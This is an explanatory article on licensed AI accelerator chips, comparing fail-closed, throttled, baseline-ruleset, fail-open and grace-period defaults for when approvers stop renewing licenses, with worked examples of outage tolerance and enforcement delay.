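# Fail-closed and fail-open defaults for licensed AI chips when approvers are unavailable

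## Licensed AI chips and what happens when approval stops coming

A licensed AI chip computes only while it holds a current, digitally signed permission from an outside party, called the approver. The approver might be a regulator, a government or a group of states acting together. No AI chip on the market appears to work this way. Researchers have proposed the idea as a way to enforce export controls and, later perhaps, international agreements on AI. Anyone who builds such a chip must decide what it does when the permission expires and no new one arrives.

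AI accelerators are processors that do many simple multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the work of training or running a neural network. Nvidia, the best-known designer, sells them to data centers as graphics processing units (GPUs). Regulators are interested in these chips because they are scarce physical objects that very few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 of them, so rules aimed at these chips would affect few other users.

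The license is a short digital message. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, it states how much work the chip may do and includes a device ID and a serial number for the license. The device ID prevents an owner from running many chips on one license. The serial number prevents reuse, because the chip rejects any license with a lower number than the last one it accepted. A meter on the chip tracks the work, and could do so by measuring elapsed time, energy, data moved to memory or clock cycles (the steady ticks that pace a processor).

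A digital signature prevents forgery of the license. The approver holds a private key, which is a secret number, and the chip stores the matching public key. The approver signs the license by combining it with the private key, and the chip uses the public key to check that the signature is valid for that license. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can create one, and changing even one digit of the license makes its signature invalid. The license can therefore be delivered by any route, even through an owner who wants to alter it. It could arrive on a memory stick, which is why the literature speaks of "offline licensing".

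A k-of-n quorum requires at least k of n approvers to sign a license before it is valid. With five approvers and a threshold of three, licenses still go out if two approvers are offline or hostile, but stop if three don't sign. A thief would need three private keys to issue licenses. Raising k makes theft harder but blocking easier. If all five must sign, any single approver can halt every chip by not signing.

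### One renewal cycle

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works the renewal out at the level of circuits. His design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the accelerator. Each sits astride some minor but necessary job, such as routing packets of data left or right, and each keeps its own counter, the usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. A renewal then goes like this:

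1. Each block generates a nonce, a random number that serves only once. Petrie specifies 128 bits, drawn from the electrical noise of a tiny circuit on the chip.
2. The chip collects the nonces and its owner forwards them to the approvers.
3. The approvers decide whether this owner may go on computing. If so, they sign the nonces with the private key. Each signature is a license for one block.
4. The owner feeds the licenses back, and each block checks its own against a public key that the manufacturer has hardwired into the circuit.
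5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. Every operation that it lets through subtracts one, and at zero the block halts.

When a block halts, the calculation around it comes out wrong, so the chip is useless well before every block has stopped. Once renewals stop, the time a chip has left is its remaining allowance divided by the rate at which it uses that allowance. An idle chip uses none of it. Restarting a chip resets the counter to zero, so a brief power cut during an approver outage would stop a machine that still had plenty of licensed work left.

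The nonce prevents reuse of old licenses, as the serial number does in the other scheme, because a license signed for one nonce is not valid for the next. With serial numbers, approvers could issue a batch of licenses for later use, but they cannot sign a nonce before the chip produces it.

To check that nonces will not repeat, Petrie assumes a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses per block per day for five years. That makes about 3.65 trillion licenses (he prints 36 trillion, which looks like a factor-of-ten slip). The chance that a fresh 128-bit nonce matches any earlier one is then around 10⁻²⁶, which is negligible. Petrie does not point out that, if every block needs its own signature, the approvers must also issue two billion licenses a day, or roughly 23,000 every second. An approver on that scale is a large online service, and such services have outages.

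Using thousands of blocks makes an attack laborious, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors. But an honest owner needs nearly all of the blocks to work. Petrie concedes that flaws in them could stop legitimate use, and expects the testing that chipmakers already apply to circuits they buy from other companies to keep that risk down.

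### Why silence has to stop the chip

Petrie calls each block a "deadman's switch", after the pedal that brakes a train when the driver's foot comes off it. If chips instead ran until they received a signed order to stop, an owner could block the order by unplugging the network cable or moving the machines into a shielded room. Petrie argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places. Even if an authentic stop message arrived, the owner could throw it away. With expiring permission, an owner who blocks the channel also blocks the next license, so the owner has to keep the channel open to keep using the chips.

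I find no hole in this for stolen or smuggled chips.

The case for a dead man's switch is weaker when a data center has a known address and a cooperative owner, because officials have other ways to control the chips. Petrie himself calls direct physical control of data centers the most straightforward way to govern them. A dead man's switch holds every owner to rules strict enough for the worst one.

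The strictness matters because missing permission has several possible causes:

- **Refusal.** The approvers have decided that this owner should stop. The scheme is working.
- **Outage.** The approvers' servers have failed, or the network between them and the chip has. Petrie's suggested remedies are licenses that last for days and emergency routes such as satellite links.
- **Dispute.** Every approver is online, but fewer than k will sign, perhaps over a quarrel that has nothing to do with the owner.
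- **Attack.** Someone has cut the link on purpose or destroyed the signing keys. Petrie notes that the loss of every key would disable the chips permanently, and recommends encrypted backups in several places.

In all four cases, the chip sends out nonces and receives no valid license. Approvers could try to distinguish refusals from outages by signing their refusals, so that the chip would stop immediately on a refusal but run for a while if it received nothing. But the refusal would have to pass through the owner, who would discard it to keep the chip running. Owners can also cause an outage whenever they like. The owners whom approvers want to stop can therefore exploit any leniency toward missing responses, while strictness also penalizes owners whose approvers are only temporarily unavailable.

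A fail-closed system blocks activity when its control signal disappears, while a fail-open system allows it. In a power cut, for example, a vault should stay locked and a fire exit should unlock. For a licensed chip, the default takes effect at the lapse, when the license runs out and no renewal has been received, whatever the reason. A fail-closed chip then stops computing, while a fail-open chip keeps running. If it can run without limit, a smuggler can defeat the scheme by unplugging a cable and waiting for the license to expire. As intermediate options, O'Gara and colleagues allow for a chip that drops to reduced capacity at expiry, and some designs fall back to a baseline ruleset, a permanent and restricted set of allowed computations.

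### From the 2024 proposals to late 2026

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed an early version in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance data center AI chip would have a hardened security module and an operating license that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. The module would block the chip if the license lapsed, so the default was fail-closed. CNAS argued that much of the technology already existed, for example in the features that keep unauthorized apps off an iPhone, and that leading firms could harden it in 18 months to four years. O'Gara and colleagues point to an existing example of selling hardware access by license, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip they already own.

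Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, proposed licensing in the same year. They divided the system into licenses, meters and "throttling actions", the limits that apply when no valid license is present. Petrie followed with a design that used chips' existing security hardware along with firmware, the low-level software built into a device. He regarded it as the fastest route to an off-switch, but a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point might defeat it, and he designed the embedded blocks of 2025 to address that weakness. Researchers working on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, aimed more broadly for a tamper-resistant processor and enclosure that could check or enforce many kinds of rules, with several parties jointly authorizing use.

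Law and industry have moved toward location checks instead. The main U.S. bill is the Chip Security Act, which House members introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's tracker page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described a push to add it and related measures to the annual defense bill, which the president would find hard to veto. The head of one advocacy group gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

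Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a critic who claims no legal expertise, quotes the committee's text. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported chips carry a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether they have been illegally diverted. The 2025 version gave 180 days. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. Periodic on-site audits would also count, as would a ping-based location check, in which a server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers away.

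The bill differs from the licensing papers in how it handles an unanswered ping. When a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the quoted text calls for a report to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, after reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. An official then has to interpret the failure. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a harsher reading, in which regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden location if they cannot rule it out. A later clause would let Commerce require "enhanced" mechanisms. If this bill ever brought operating licenses into American law, it would probably do so through that clause, and by Rehman's count that could take about four years from enactment.

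Even location checks met resistance. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could meet the mandates.

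In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor the health of their GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* notes that it can also give their approximate location. On 30 November 2026, with its chief executive about to face Congress over smuggled chips, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it verifies which chips a provider has, and where, for Commerce Department audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is about as many as one frontier developer uses for training. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery. As reported, neither the tool nor the checks would switch a chip off, and TechRadar's *Buying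 Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no penalty for customers who fail to comply.

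## What a chip can do when its license runs out

Published designs range from a chip that stops working when its license lapses to one that carries on as before. Two imaginary users help to show the drawbacks of each. One is a hospital with a single server of eight AI chips, used for inference, which means running a finished model. The model reads X-rays and drafts reports. The other is a developer with 100,000 chips, about as many as frontier developers use, halfway through a three-month run to train a new model. Both licenses expire at midnight, and no renewal has arrived.

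### Full halt

Under the strictest rule, the chip stops computing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the sequence for a chip whose firmware enforces the license. The firmware counts clock cycles against an allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and searches its memory for an unused license. If it finds one, it resumes work. Otherwise it sends an error message requesting more licenses and runs nothing until a valid one arrives.

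Petrie's 2025 hardware design, which has thousands of security blocks, also halts the chip. In both cases a new license restarts it. Permanent destruction is a separate mechanism, meant as a response to tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview of the flexHEG proposal, suggests that a chip could burn out its own microscopic fuses if someone breaks into its enclosure. That mechanism would be kept apart from the processor that enforces the rules, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

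A halt is comparatively easy to build because the chip does not need to know what it is computing. In 2024 Petrie guessed that the firmware would be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other work. He estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. A halt would also let regulators stop licensed chips generally, by delaying everyone's licenses, if a frontier system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities.

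That simplicity has a drawback for the hospital, whose server shuts down at midnight along with the developer's cluster, although nobody considers its X-ray work a threat. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a complete shutdown too drastic, because not every threat requires one and it disrupts other work on the same system. The paper is mainly about a dangerous model already running on the chip, but the objection applies just as well to a lapsed license. If the hospital rented its server from a cloud company with a single license for all its customers, a dispute over another customer could shut the server down.

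In the 2025 hardware design, the security blocks keep separate counts that may not all run out at the same moment, so an expiring chip might also briefly return wrong answers instead of none. A hospital's software would need to stop using the chip before the first count ran out.

An honest owner's chip could also halt even if its license hasn't lapsed. Petrie's firmware design could compare several meters to catch tampering and discard the remaining allowance if they disagree, but a broken meter would look the same as a tampered one. Dishonest owners would try to stop the meter, find work that avoids the checks, or disable the halt itself. Petrie offers no general defense against disabling the halt, because that depends on how the manufacturer builds it.

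### Reduced capacity

O'Gara and colleagues allow for a milder default, in which the chip runs at reduced capacity. The limit could apply to everything the chip does or to only one capability, such as moving data to memory. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, RAND's 2024 licensing scheme would cut a GPU with an expired license to 1% of normal performance.

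At 1% of normal speed, an X-ray report that took the hospital's server two seconds takes three minutes and twenty seconds. The server can still produce 18 reports an hour, which may be enough for a small hospital but not for a large one. The developer's remaining six weeks of training take more than eleven years. Its 100,000 chips now do the work of 1,000, which is still a lot of computing, but it has to house a hundred chips to get the output of one. The same ratio would make the chips very unattractive to a smuggler.

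A flat cut in chip speed slows the hospital and the developer by the same factor, even though only the developer is doing something the approvers might want to stop. Cutting the links between servers would target the developer better, because training on 100,000 chips requires a constant, heavy exchange of data, while the hospital's model fits inside one server. The links within each server would have to stay, since the hospital's eight chips may need to exchange data with one another. But some inference runs across many servers, so a hospital with a much larger model would lose service too.

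Nobody has yet built a chip that throttles itself when its license runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates chip-level limits on networking as speculative, because Nvidia's H100 has fast links but no enforced cap on them. A throttled chip is probably harder to secure than a halted one, since most of it has to keep working and an attacker only needs to remove the limit. O'Gara and colleagues call for more research on how attackers could get around throttling on current chips.

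### A permanent baseline ruleset

A baseline ruleset limits what kind of work an expired chip can do, rather than how fast it runs. The idea comes from the flexHEG proposal, in which a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world can inspect the data going in and out and block work that breaks the current rules. These rules can also expire, for example if the owner doesn't install a firmware update every three months. When the license or the rules expire, the device could fall back to a smaller set of permissions that no approver can revoke.

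Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of permission that could go into the baseline.

**Small clusters.** The device allows any computation if it can confirm that it is in a small cluster with limited bandwidth to the outside. Without the bandwidth limit, an owner could connect thousands of small clusters into a large one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest setting the maximum cluster size at roughly what malicious actors could get anyway, such as a small cluster of consumer chips. Blocking computations that people can easily run on other chips would achieve little.

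Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how devices could form a closed cluster:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, using their device IDs.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices on its list.
3. It generates a random session key for encrypting everything it sends, and gives that key only to those devices, encrypted with their public keys.
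4. The receiving devices decrypt the session key and use it to read the traffic. A chip outside the cluster cannot read any of it.

The public keys in step 2 could come from an outside authority that approves each cluster or from a table stored on the device. After the license lapses, the device can rely only on the stored table, because the outside authority may be the approver that is unavailable. The maximum cluster size would therefore have to be part of the device's permanent rules. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fastest links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and less with dedicated hardware.

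The lapse would barely affect the hospital, because its eight chips form a small cluster and X-rays and reports need little bandwidth. A cap of eight chips would split the developer's cluster into 12,500 separate groups. None of them could train a frontier model, but each could run inference at full speed, so the developer would lose its training run and keep a very large inference business. The same would be true of a smuggler, so this baseline does a lot to prevent the training of new models but very little to prevent the misuse of existing ones.

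Small groups of chips might also work together within the bandwidth limit. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a mixture of experts, a system made of several neural networks that each handle some of the inputs. The networks exchange little data, so it is hard to detect from a single chip that it is part of a larger system. They expect this workaround to be limited because smaller networks perform worse. That seems plausible, but any new training method that needs less communication would weaken the bandwidth limit.

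Authorities could sign specific workloads as safe, such as inference on one model with certain safeguards or common scientific simulations. Chips could then run those workloads forever without a license, even in clusters too large to run arbitrary workloads without one. If authorities signed most popular models, most inference chips could run without a license by design, and only owners who wanted to develop new models would have to apply for one.

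The guarantee processor would need a way to recognize a signed workload. In one option from Petrie and Aarne's report, the developer declares every step of a computation in advance, and the device checks that the chip follows the declaration. This works for a fixed number of inference steps on an ordinary dense network, but not for a sparse mixture of experts, where the input determines which parts of the network run.

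Under this version, the hospital can keep using its X-ray model if someone signed it before the lapse. If the hospital retrained the model on its own patients last month, the updated model needs its own signature, which may be impossible to get after midnight. The developer can use the whole cluster to serve approved models, but it can't continue training its unfinished model.

Permanent approval has dangers. Petrie and colleagues warn that a state with the power to approve its own workloads could undermine international rules, and that a model's potential for misuse may emerge long after its release. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a related list of approved models for an agreement that would ban certain kinds of AI research. It gives the reason that it is hard to rule out that a given model might do the banned research. Developers could filter a model's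 training data, train it to refuse or test it, but mistakes in approving models would still be likely. Approvers can remove a mistaken entry from an ordinary list but not from a baseline.

The case for accepting these risks is that a baseline limits the approvers' power. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. If every small-scale computation is allowed, no group of governments can use the chips to censor small models everywhere. A baseline would also make a lapse much less frightening. A state that disliked a new ruleset could refuse it and keep using its chips within the baseline, so it might not insist on a veto over every change, and approvers might not need a separate way to extend the old rules when they cannot agree on new ones.

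The same reports raise serious objections, the first of which is that nobody could reliably repair a flaw in the baseline. Approvers could issue a patch, but an owner who liked the flaw could decline it, let the license lapse and keep using the old version. Preventing this would require giving approvers the power to change the baseline, which would then no longer protect owners from them.

Choosing the level is also difficult. Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous baseline leaves little for the license to control, while a very strict one is almost the same as having no baseline. The right level will also change over time. In the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that once someone has demonstrated a frontier capability, reproducing it keeps getting cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve. A permanent cap of eight chips would therefore allow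 more dangerous work every year.

Petrie and colleagues would answer that bad actors can always find that much computing elsewhere. This is a good argument while ungoverned chips are common, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that their share will fall if every new accelerator ships with governance features and older chips gradually leave service. The baseline could then become the easiest source of unrestricted computing.

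Aarne and Petrie expect that major powers would find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely, even if all their other computing kept running. The baseline solves the problem for the hospital but not for the developer. They also consider the baseline technically very challenging for early flexHEG devices and suggest adding it later, so the first chips to require licenses might well have to either halt or use a cruder fallback.

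### Running on and reporting

A chip could also keep running at full speed after its license lapses and leave a record, so that people rather than the chip would impose any penalty. The chip would use attestation, which means signing a statement about its own state, such as which firmware it has loaded, with a private key that its owner cannot read. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough if the only purpose is to make credible statements, because each statement shows which rules the device was running. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that chips attest at regular intervals, with inspections where needed for those that are not always online.

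If chips keep running after their licenses expire, a hospital can keep working, and at worst someone calls to ask why its renewal is late. But an AI developer can also finish its training run if officials need six weeks to notice the missed renewal, argue about it and agree on a penalty.

Reports can also mislead. Aarne and Petrie consider a regime in which owners attest that they have installed the latest rules and face retaliation if they have not. If the chips can go back to earlier firmware, an owner can attest to the new rules and then secretly restore the old ones. If they cannot, a state can delay the update until its rivals have installed it, leaving it the only one able to break the new rules.

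If chips keep running under monitoring after their licenses expire, enforcement depends on the penalty for evading that monitoring. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticized a draft of the Chip Security Act for not saying what would happen to users who faked their chips' location signals. CNAS proposed operating licenses partly for this situation, so that a user who refused a legally required verification process could lose the use of the chip. That penalty would bring back the shutdown that a fail-open default avoids. If the monitoring loses credibility, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states may demand full visibility into every workload or, as a last resort, power off their chips and let rival inspectors check. A fail-open regime could therefore end with every chip shut down, including the hospital's.

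Reporting has one strong argument in its favor, at least between great powers. Aarne and Petrie model two states that must each decide whether to keep an agreement or secretly break it. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state. Breaking it starts an unrestricted race, and a state does better to keep the agreement if

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

where W is the value of winning the race, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the state that breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Losing the race counts as zero, the same as a catastrophe. With W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as q is below 0.74.

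If chips only report, both sides still have all their computing power when one of them cheats. The other can respond quickly, which keeps q near 0.5 and the left side of the formula at about 0.68. If chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly learns to unlock its own chips faces a rival whose chips are still locked. If that raises q to 0.9 (an illustrative figure), the left side rises to about 1.2 and cheating becomes worthwhile. The result depends heavily on W. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, cheating is worthwhile unless q stays below about 0.56, which is only slightly above its value under reporting alone.

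Aarne and Petrie also note that if a reporting agreement collapses, every state has a large stock of unrestricted chips and can start the forbidden work at once. Their model treats each state as a single decision-maker with one payoff, so it applies better to treaties than to smugglers, who have no agreement to preserve.

### Rules that can only loosen

If nothing forces owners to install updates, they will accept only the ones that benefit them. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet, because the rules on a chip can become more permissive but never stricter. The chip still enforces its current rules, but it has no expiry date, so an outage at the approvers changes nothing, and no later government can add a requirement that chips report home.

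A ratchet works very well for the hospital. The developer can finish its run if the original rules allowed training on 100,000 chips. If they prohibited it, the run could never have started without an update. A ratchet does almost nothing for export controls, because someone who stole the cluster would keep every permission it had on the day of the theft.

Aarne and Petrie think new chips could reasonably start with a ban on all workloads above a moderate amount of computing if a major incident had convinced governments that the danger was real but left its extent unclear. Updates would then add exceptions as people learned which work was safe. The first chips would go to data centers that run approved inference, and research would move to them later. Owners would still have a reason to update, because chips used for research could withhold advanced models from any device that couldn't prove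 its firmware was recent.

The drawbacks resemble those of the baseline. Nobody can make an owner patch a security flaw in the original firmware, and better algorithms may make work below the threshold dangerous. A ratchet also works only if the first rules are very strict, because a government that began with lenient rules, as governments usually do with a new technology, could not tighten them when evidence of danger arrived.

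In a related arrangement, the restriction expires instead of the permission. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner locks its devices into a set of rules for a fixed term and cannot cancel early. When the term ends, the rules no longer apply. To avoid a sudden gap, the parties would promise to renew some time before the old commitment ran out, so that a missed renewal warned the others while the rules still held. The chips keep running when approvers are unavailable because they don't need an approver's signature. The arrangement suits rivals who each want proof of the other's restraint, but a thief could wait for the term to end.

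### Why plain fail-open cancels the license

The loosest default is plain fail-open, in which a chip keeps running after its license lapses, with no limit and no rules that still apply. This avoids shutting down a hospital's chips by accident, but the license gives the approvers no control, because the chip runs whether they sign a renewal or refuse.

Because an owner can block any order to stop, Petrie and colleagues regard refusing to renew a chip's license as the only reliable way to shut it down remotely. This doesn't work if the chip fails open, because it keeps running after its license expires.

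Failing open also weakens any conditions that approvers attach to a license. Petrie and Aarne suggest that approvers could renew only after auditors had seen evidence that the owner was following the rules, and that each license could name the oldest firmware version still allowed, which would force owners to install updates. A fail-open chip makes both conditions optional. The developer could disconnect its cluster on the first day, ignore every audit and update, and wait for the license to expire. The hospital would probably keep renewing out of habit or respect for the law, so the system would restrict only the owners least likely to break the rules.

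A chip that keeps running for a fixed time after its license expires does not have this problem, because the extra time ends whether or not the owner reconnects.

### Running on only when an outage is proven

A chip can't tell by itself whether its approvers are offline or have refused approval, so it can't apply a rule that lets it keep running only during an outage. Contacting five approvers instead of one doesn't help, since the owner controls the route to all five.

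Evidence of an outage therefore has to come from someone else and reach the chip through its owner. To prevent forgery, the notice must carry a signature from a party that the chip already trusts. It also needs a serial number or a fresh random number from the chip, as in an ordinary license, or the owner could save a notice from one outage and present it at every later lapse. Finally, it has to specify how long the chip may run. Such a notice is itself a license, because it is a signed message from a trusted party that lets a chip compute for a set time.

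The chip also cannot look for proof that the approvers signed nothing. Petrie and Aarne, writing about firmware updates, observe that showing a signature was never made would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key. In an outage, nobody can reach those devices.

A separate body for certifying outages could still be useful. If it had its own servers and keys, both it and the approvers would have to fail before the hospital lost service. But the chip would still need a default for when that body is offline. An attacker would also have a second target, and would need to deceive or break into only the weaker of the two. A general notice that let every chip run during an outage would let stolen ones run too, unless the certifier kept an up-to-date list of exceptions, and then it would be doing the approvers' job.

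Even with an honest certifier, an owner could still benefit from causing a real outage. If the approvers had refused to renew its license, the owner could knock them offline, the certifier would correctly confirm the outage, and the owner's 100,000 chips could run again.

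## License length, grace periods and stored licenses

Chips that halt when their license expires and chips that only slow down both run normally until then. How long that takes depends on how much running time the approvers grant at once, and published figures for this differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

The shortest proposed interval is ten minutes. In *flexHEG*, a talk on what such hardware should be able to do, Dalrymple (2025) suggested that approvers should be able to change a chip's rules "every 10 minutes maybe", fast enough to respond to an AI catastrophe. A chip that could receive new rules this often could still be able to run for a week without them.

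In his 2025 hardware design, Petrie recommends licenses that last for days. Aarne and Petrie suggest about three months for flexHEG firmware, and perhaps one month for the earliest versions, when approvers might need to fix bugs quickly. Each update would state its own lifetime, so approvers could lengthen it as the firmware became more stable, or shorten it if AI development became so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

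Other proposals limit licenses by work instead of days. In his 2024 firmware paper, Petrie gives an example license for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about 6.8 days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give each chip a budget of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, so that a run above a certain size would need new approval partway through. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a scheme in which the people affected by an AI agent decide at intervals whether it may keep running. The license has both a budget and a time window, and the chip halts when either runs out.

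### Outage tolerance and enforcement delay

Let V be the validity period, the time a chip can run on a fresh license, and R the time between renewals. Assume each renewal restores the full V.

The chip has V of running time left just after a renewal and V − R just before the next one. An outage can begin at any point between renewals, so the chip is certain to keep running only through outages shorter than V − R.

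The same arithmetic governs refusals. Suppose the approvers renew a license in the morning and learn something alarming about the owner in the afternoon. The owner already holds nearly V of running time and can discard any message that would cut it short. So:

Outage that a chip is sure to survive = V − R

Longest run after a refusal = V

With a seven-day license and daily renewal, chips keep running through any outage shorter than six days, or almost seven days if the outage begins right after a renewal. An owner who is refused renewal can also keep running the chips for up to seven days.

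The gap between the two results is R, which approvers can shrink by renewing licenses more often. Hourly renewal would raise the guaranteed buffer to six days and 23 hours, while the refused owner would still get seven days. Renewing even more often would add less than an hour to the buffer, so every further day of outage tolerance gives a refused owner another day of computing.

If chips renew a seven-day license every ten minutes, approvers also learn within minutes when a cluster stops renewing, and they have most of a week to find out why before the license expires. New rules reach connected owners almost at once, and only an owner who cuts the connection can keep operating under the old ones for the full seven days.

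Petrie and Aarne warn that very frequent renewals burden operators, especially where the chips have no outside network connection. Petrie's hardware design makes this worse because each chip must send out nonces before it can receive a license. He estimates about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data and concedes that this may worry owners who fear leaks. If that is the amount per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out a gigabyte at every renewal. That data would be random numbers, which look just like encrypted secrets.

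Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, devices that physically let data flow in only one direction. Approvers could then send in licenses as often as they liked, and nothing could leak out by the same path. Dalrymple wants all the core functions of a flexHEG to work behind such a diode. Licenses that use nonces would not work there, because the chip has to send each nonce out to the approver. A one-way feed therefore suits only licenses that carry serial numbers or dates.

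The end of an outage also needs planning, because every chip will request a license at once. Suppose the approvers' servers can handle only one normal day's renewals per day. If they serve the chips closest to expiry first, every chip is still guaranteed to survive a six-day outage. If they serve requests in random order, some chips will wait an extra day, and the guarantee falls to five days.

### What a refused owner can do in a week

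Take the developer with 100,000 chips. Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the rating of an H100, and that training achieves 35% of that speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In a week the cluster performs:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about the same amount of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer would pass that threshold in a little over three days.

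The same assumptions give the work that the cluster could do over each of the proposed intervals:

| Time without renewal | Where the figure comes from | Work by 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Dalrymple, interval between rule changes | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
| 1 day | Petrie, example of daily licenses | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6.8 days | Petrie, example firmware license | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30 days | Aarne and Petrie, first flexHEG versions | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
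| 90 days | Aarne and Petrie, later versions | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A week of unlicensed training from scratch is less alarming than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and is now far behind the frontier. But the developer is already partway through a 13-week run, and if approvers refuse renewal in the last week, it can finish the model before its license expires. To stop a run by refusing renewal, approvers have to decide at least V before it ends. With a 90-day license, even a refusal on the first day of a three-month run might not stop it.

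Long licenses can still deter smuggling. Someone who buys stolen chips wants years of use from them, and a chip with three months left on its license is almost as bad a purchase as one with a week left. A regime that only enforced export controls could therefore issue licenses long enough to last through long approver outages. Approvers need short licenses if they want to pause frontier training in an emergency. Part of the disagreement over license length comes from this difference in purpose.

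Approvers could also give different owners licenses of different lengths. The hospital's eight chips, running at full speed for 90 days, perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of what the developer's cluster does in a week. A 90-day license for the hospital and a seven-day license for the developer would protect the hospital from almost any outage while barely weakening enforcement. But a dishonest developer could register its cluster as 12,500 small hospitals. To prevent this, approvers would have to know who really owned the chips, or the chips would need a cap on cluster size like the one in the baseline proposals.

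### Grace periods

A grace period starts when the license expires. The chip keeps running for a set time, then enters the state its designers chose for a lapse.

A chip that runs at full speed during its grace period effectively has a longer license. If the license has length V and is renewed every R, a chip with a grace period of length G can keep running through any outage shorter than V + G − R. An owner who is refused renewal can keep running it for up to V + G. A seven-day license with 21 days of full-speed grace therefore lets a chip run as long as a 28-day license does. It is slightly worse for approvers, because they can shorten the license of an owner they distrust but can't shorten a grace period built into every chip's firmware.

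Slowing the chips during the grace period limits what a refused developer can do with the extra time. If chips run at 10% of normal speed for the 21 days, the developer gets the equivalent of 2.1 extra days of work, about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of what it would get at full speed. The hospital's two-second X-ray report would take 20 seconds, so its server could still produce 180 an hour. With daily renewal, the hospital could get through an outage of nearly 27 days, while a refused developer could do only nine days' worth of full-speed work over four weeks.

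Most users could tolerate this kind of grace period, and it seems a better use of throttling than slowing an expired chip permanently. But it only helps owners with spare capacity. A large hospital that needs 1,000 reports an hour would run short on the first day, and a training run slowed to a tenth of its speed would practically stop.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes something similar for chips that have to report at regular intervals. A chip that misses its reporting window loses some capabilities but doesn't shut down immediately, so that services keep running and the owner has a reason to restore contact. The proposal doesn't set an end date for the restricted state, which a grace period needs. Without one, the restriction is the permanent reduced capacity described in the last section.

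The limits could also tighten gradually. A chip might slow from full speed to zero in a straight line over 21 days, so an owner who was refused a license would still get the equivalent of 10.5 days of full-speed work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues for such continuous controls instead of on/off switches, though for use against a dangerous model that is already running. It also cites a finding that hardware enforcement mechanisms remain mostly policy proposals, with few designs that an engineer could build.

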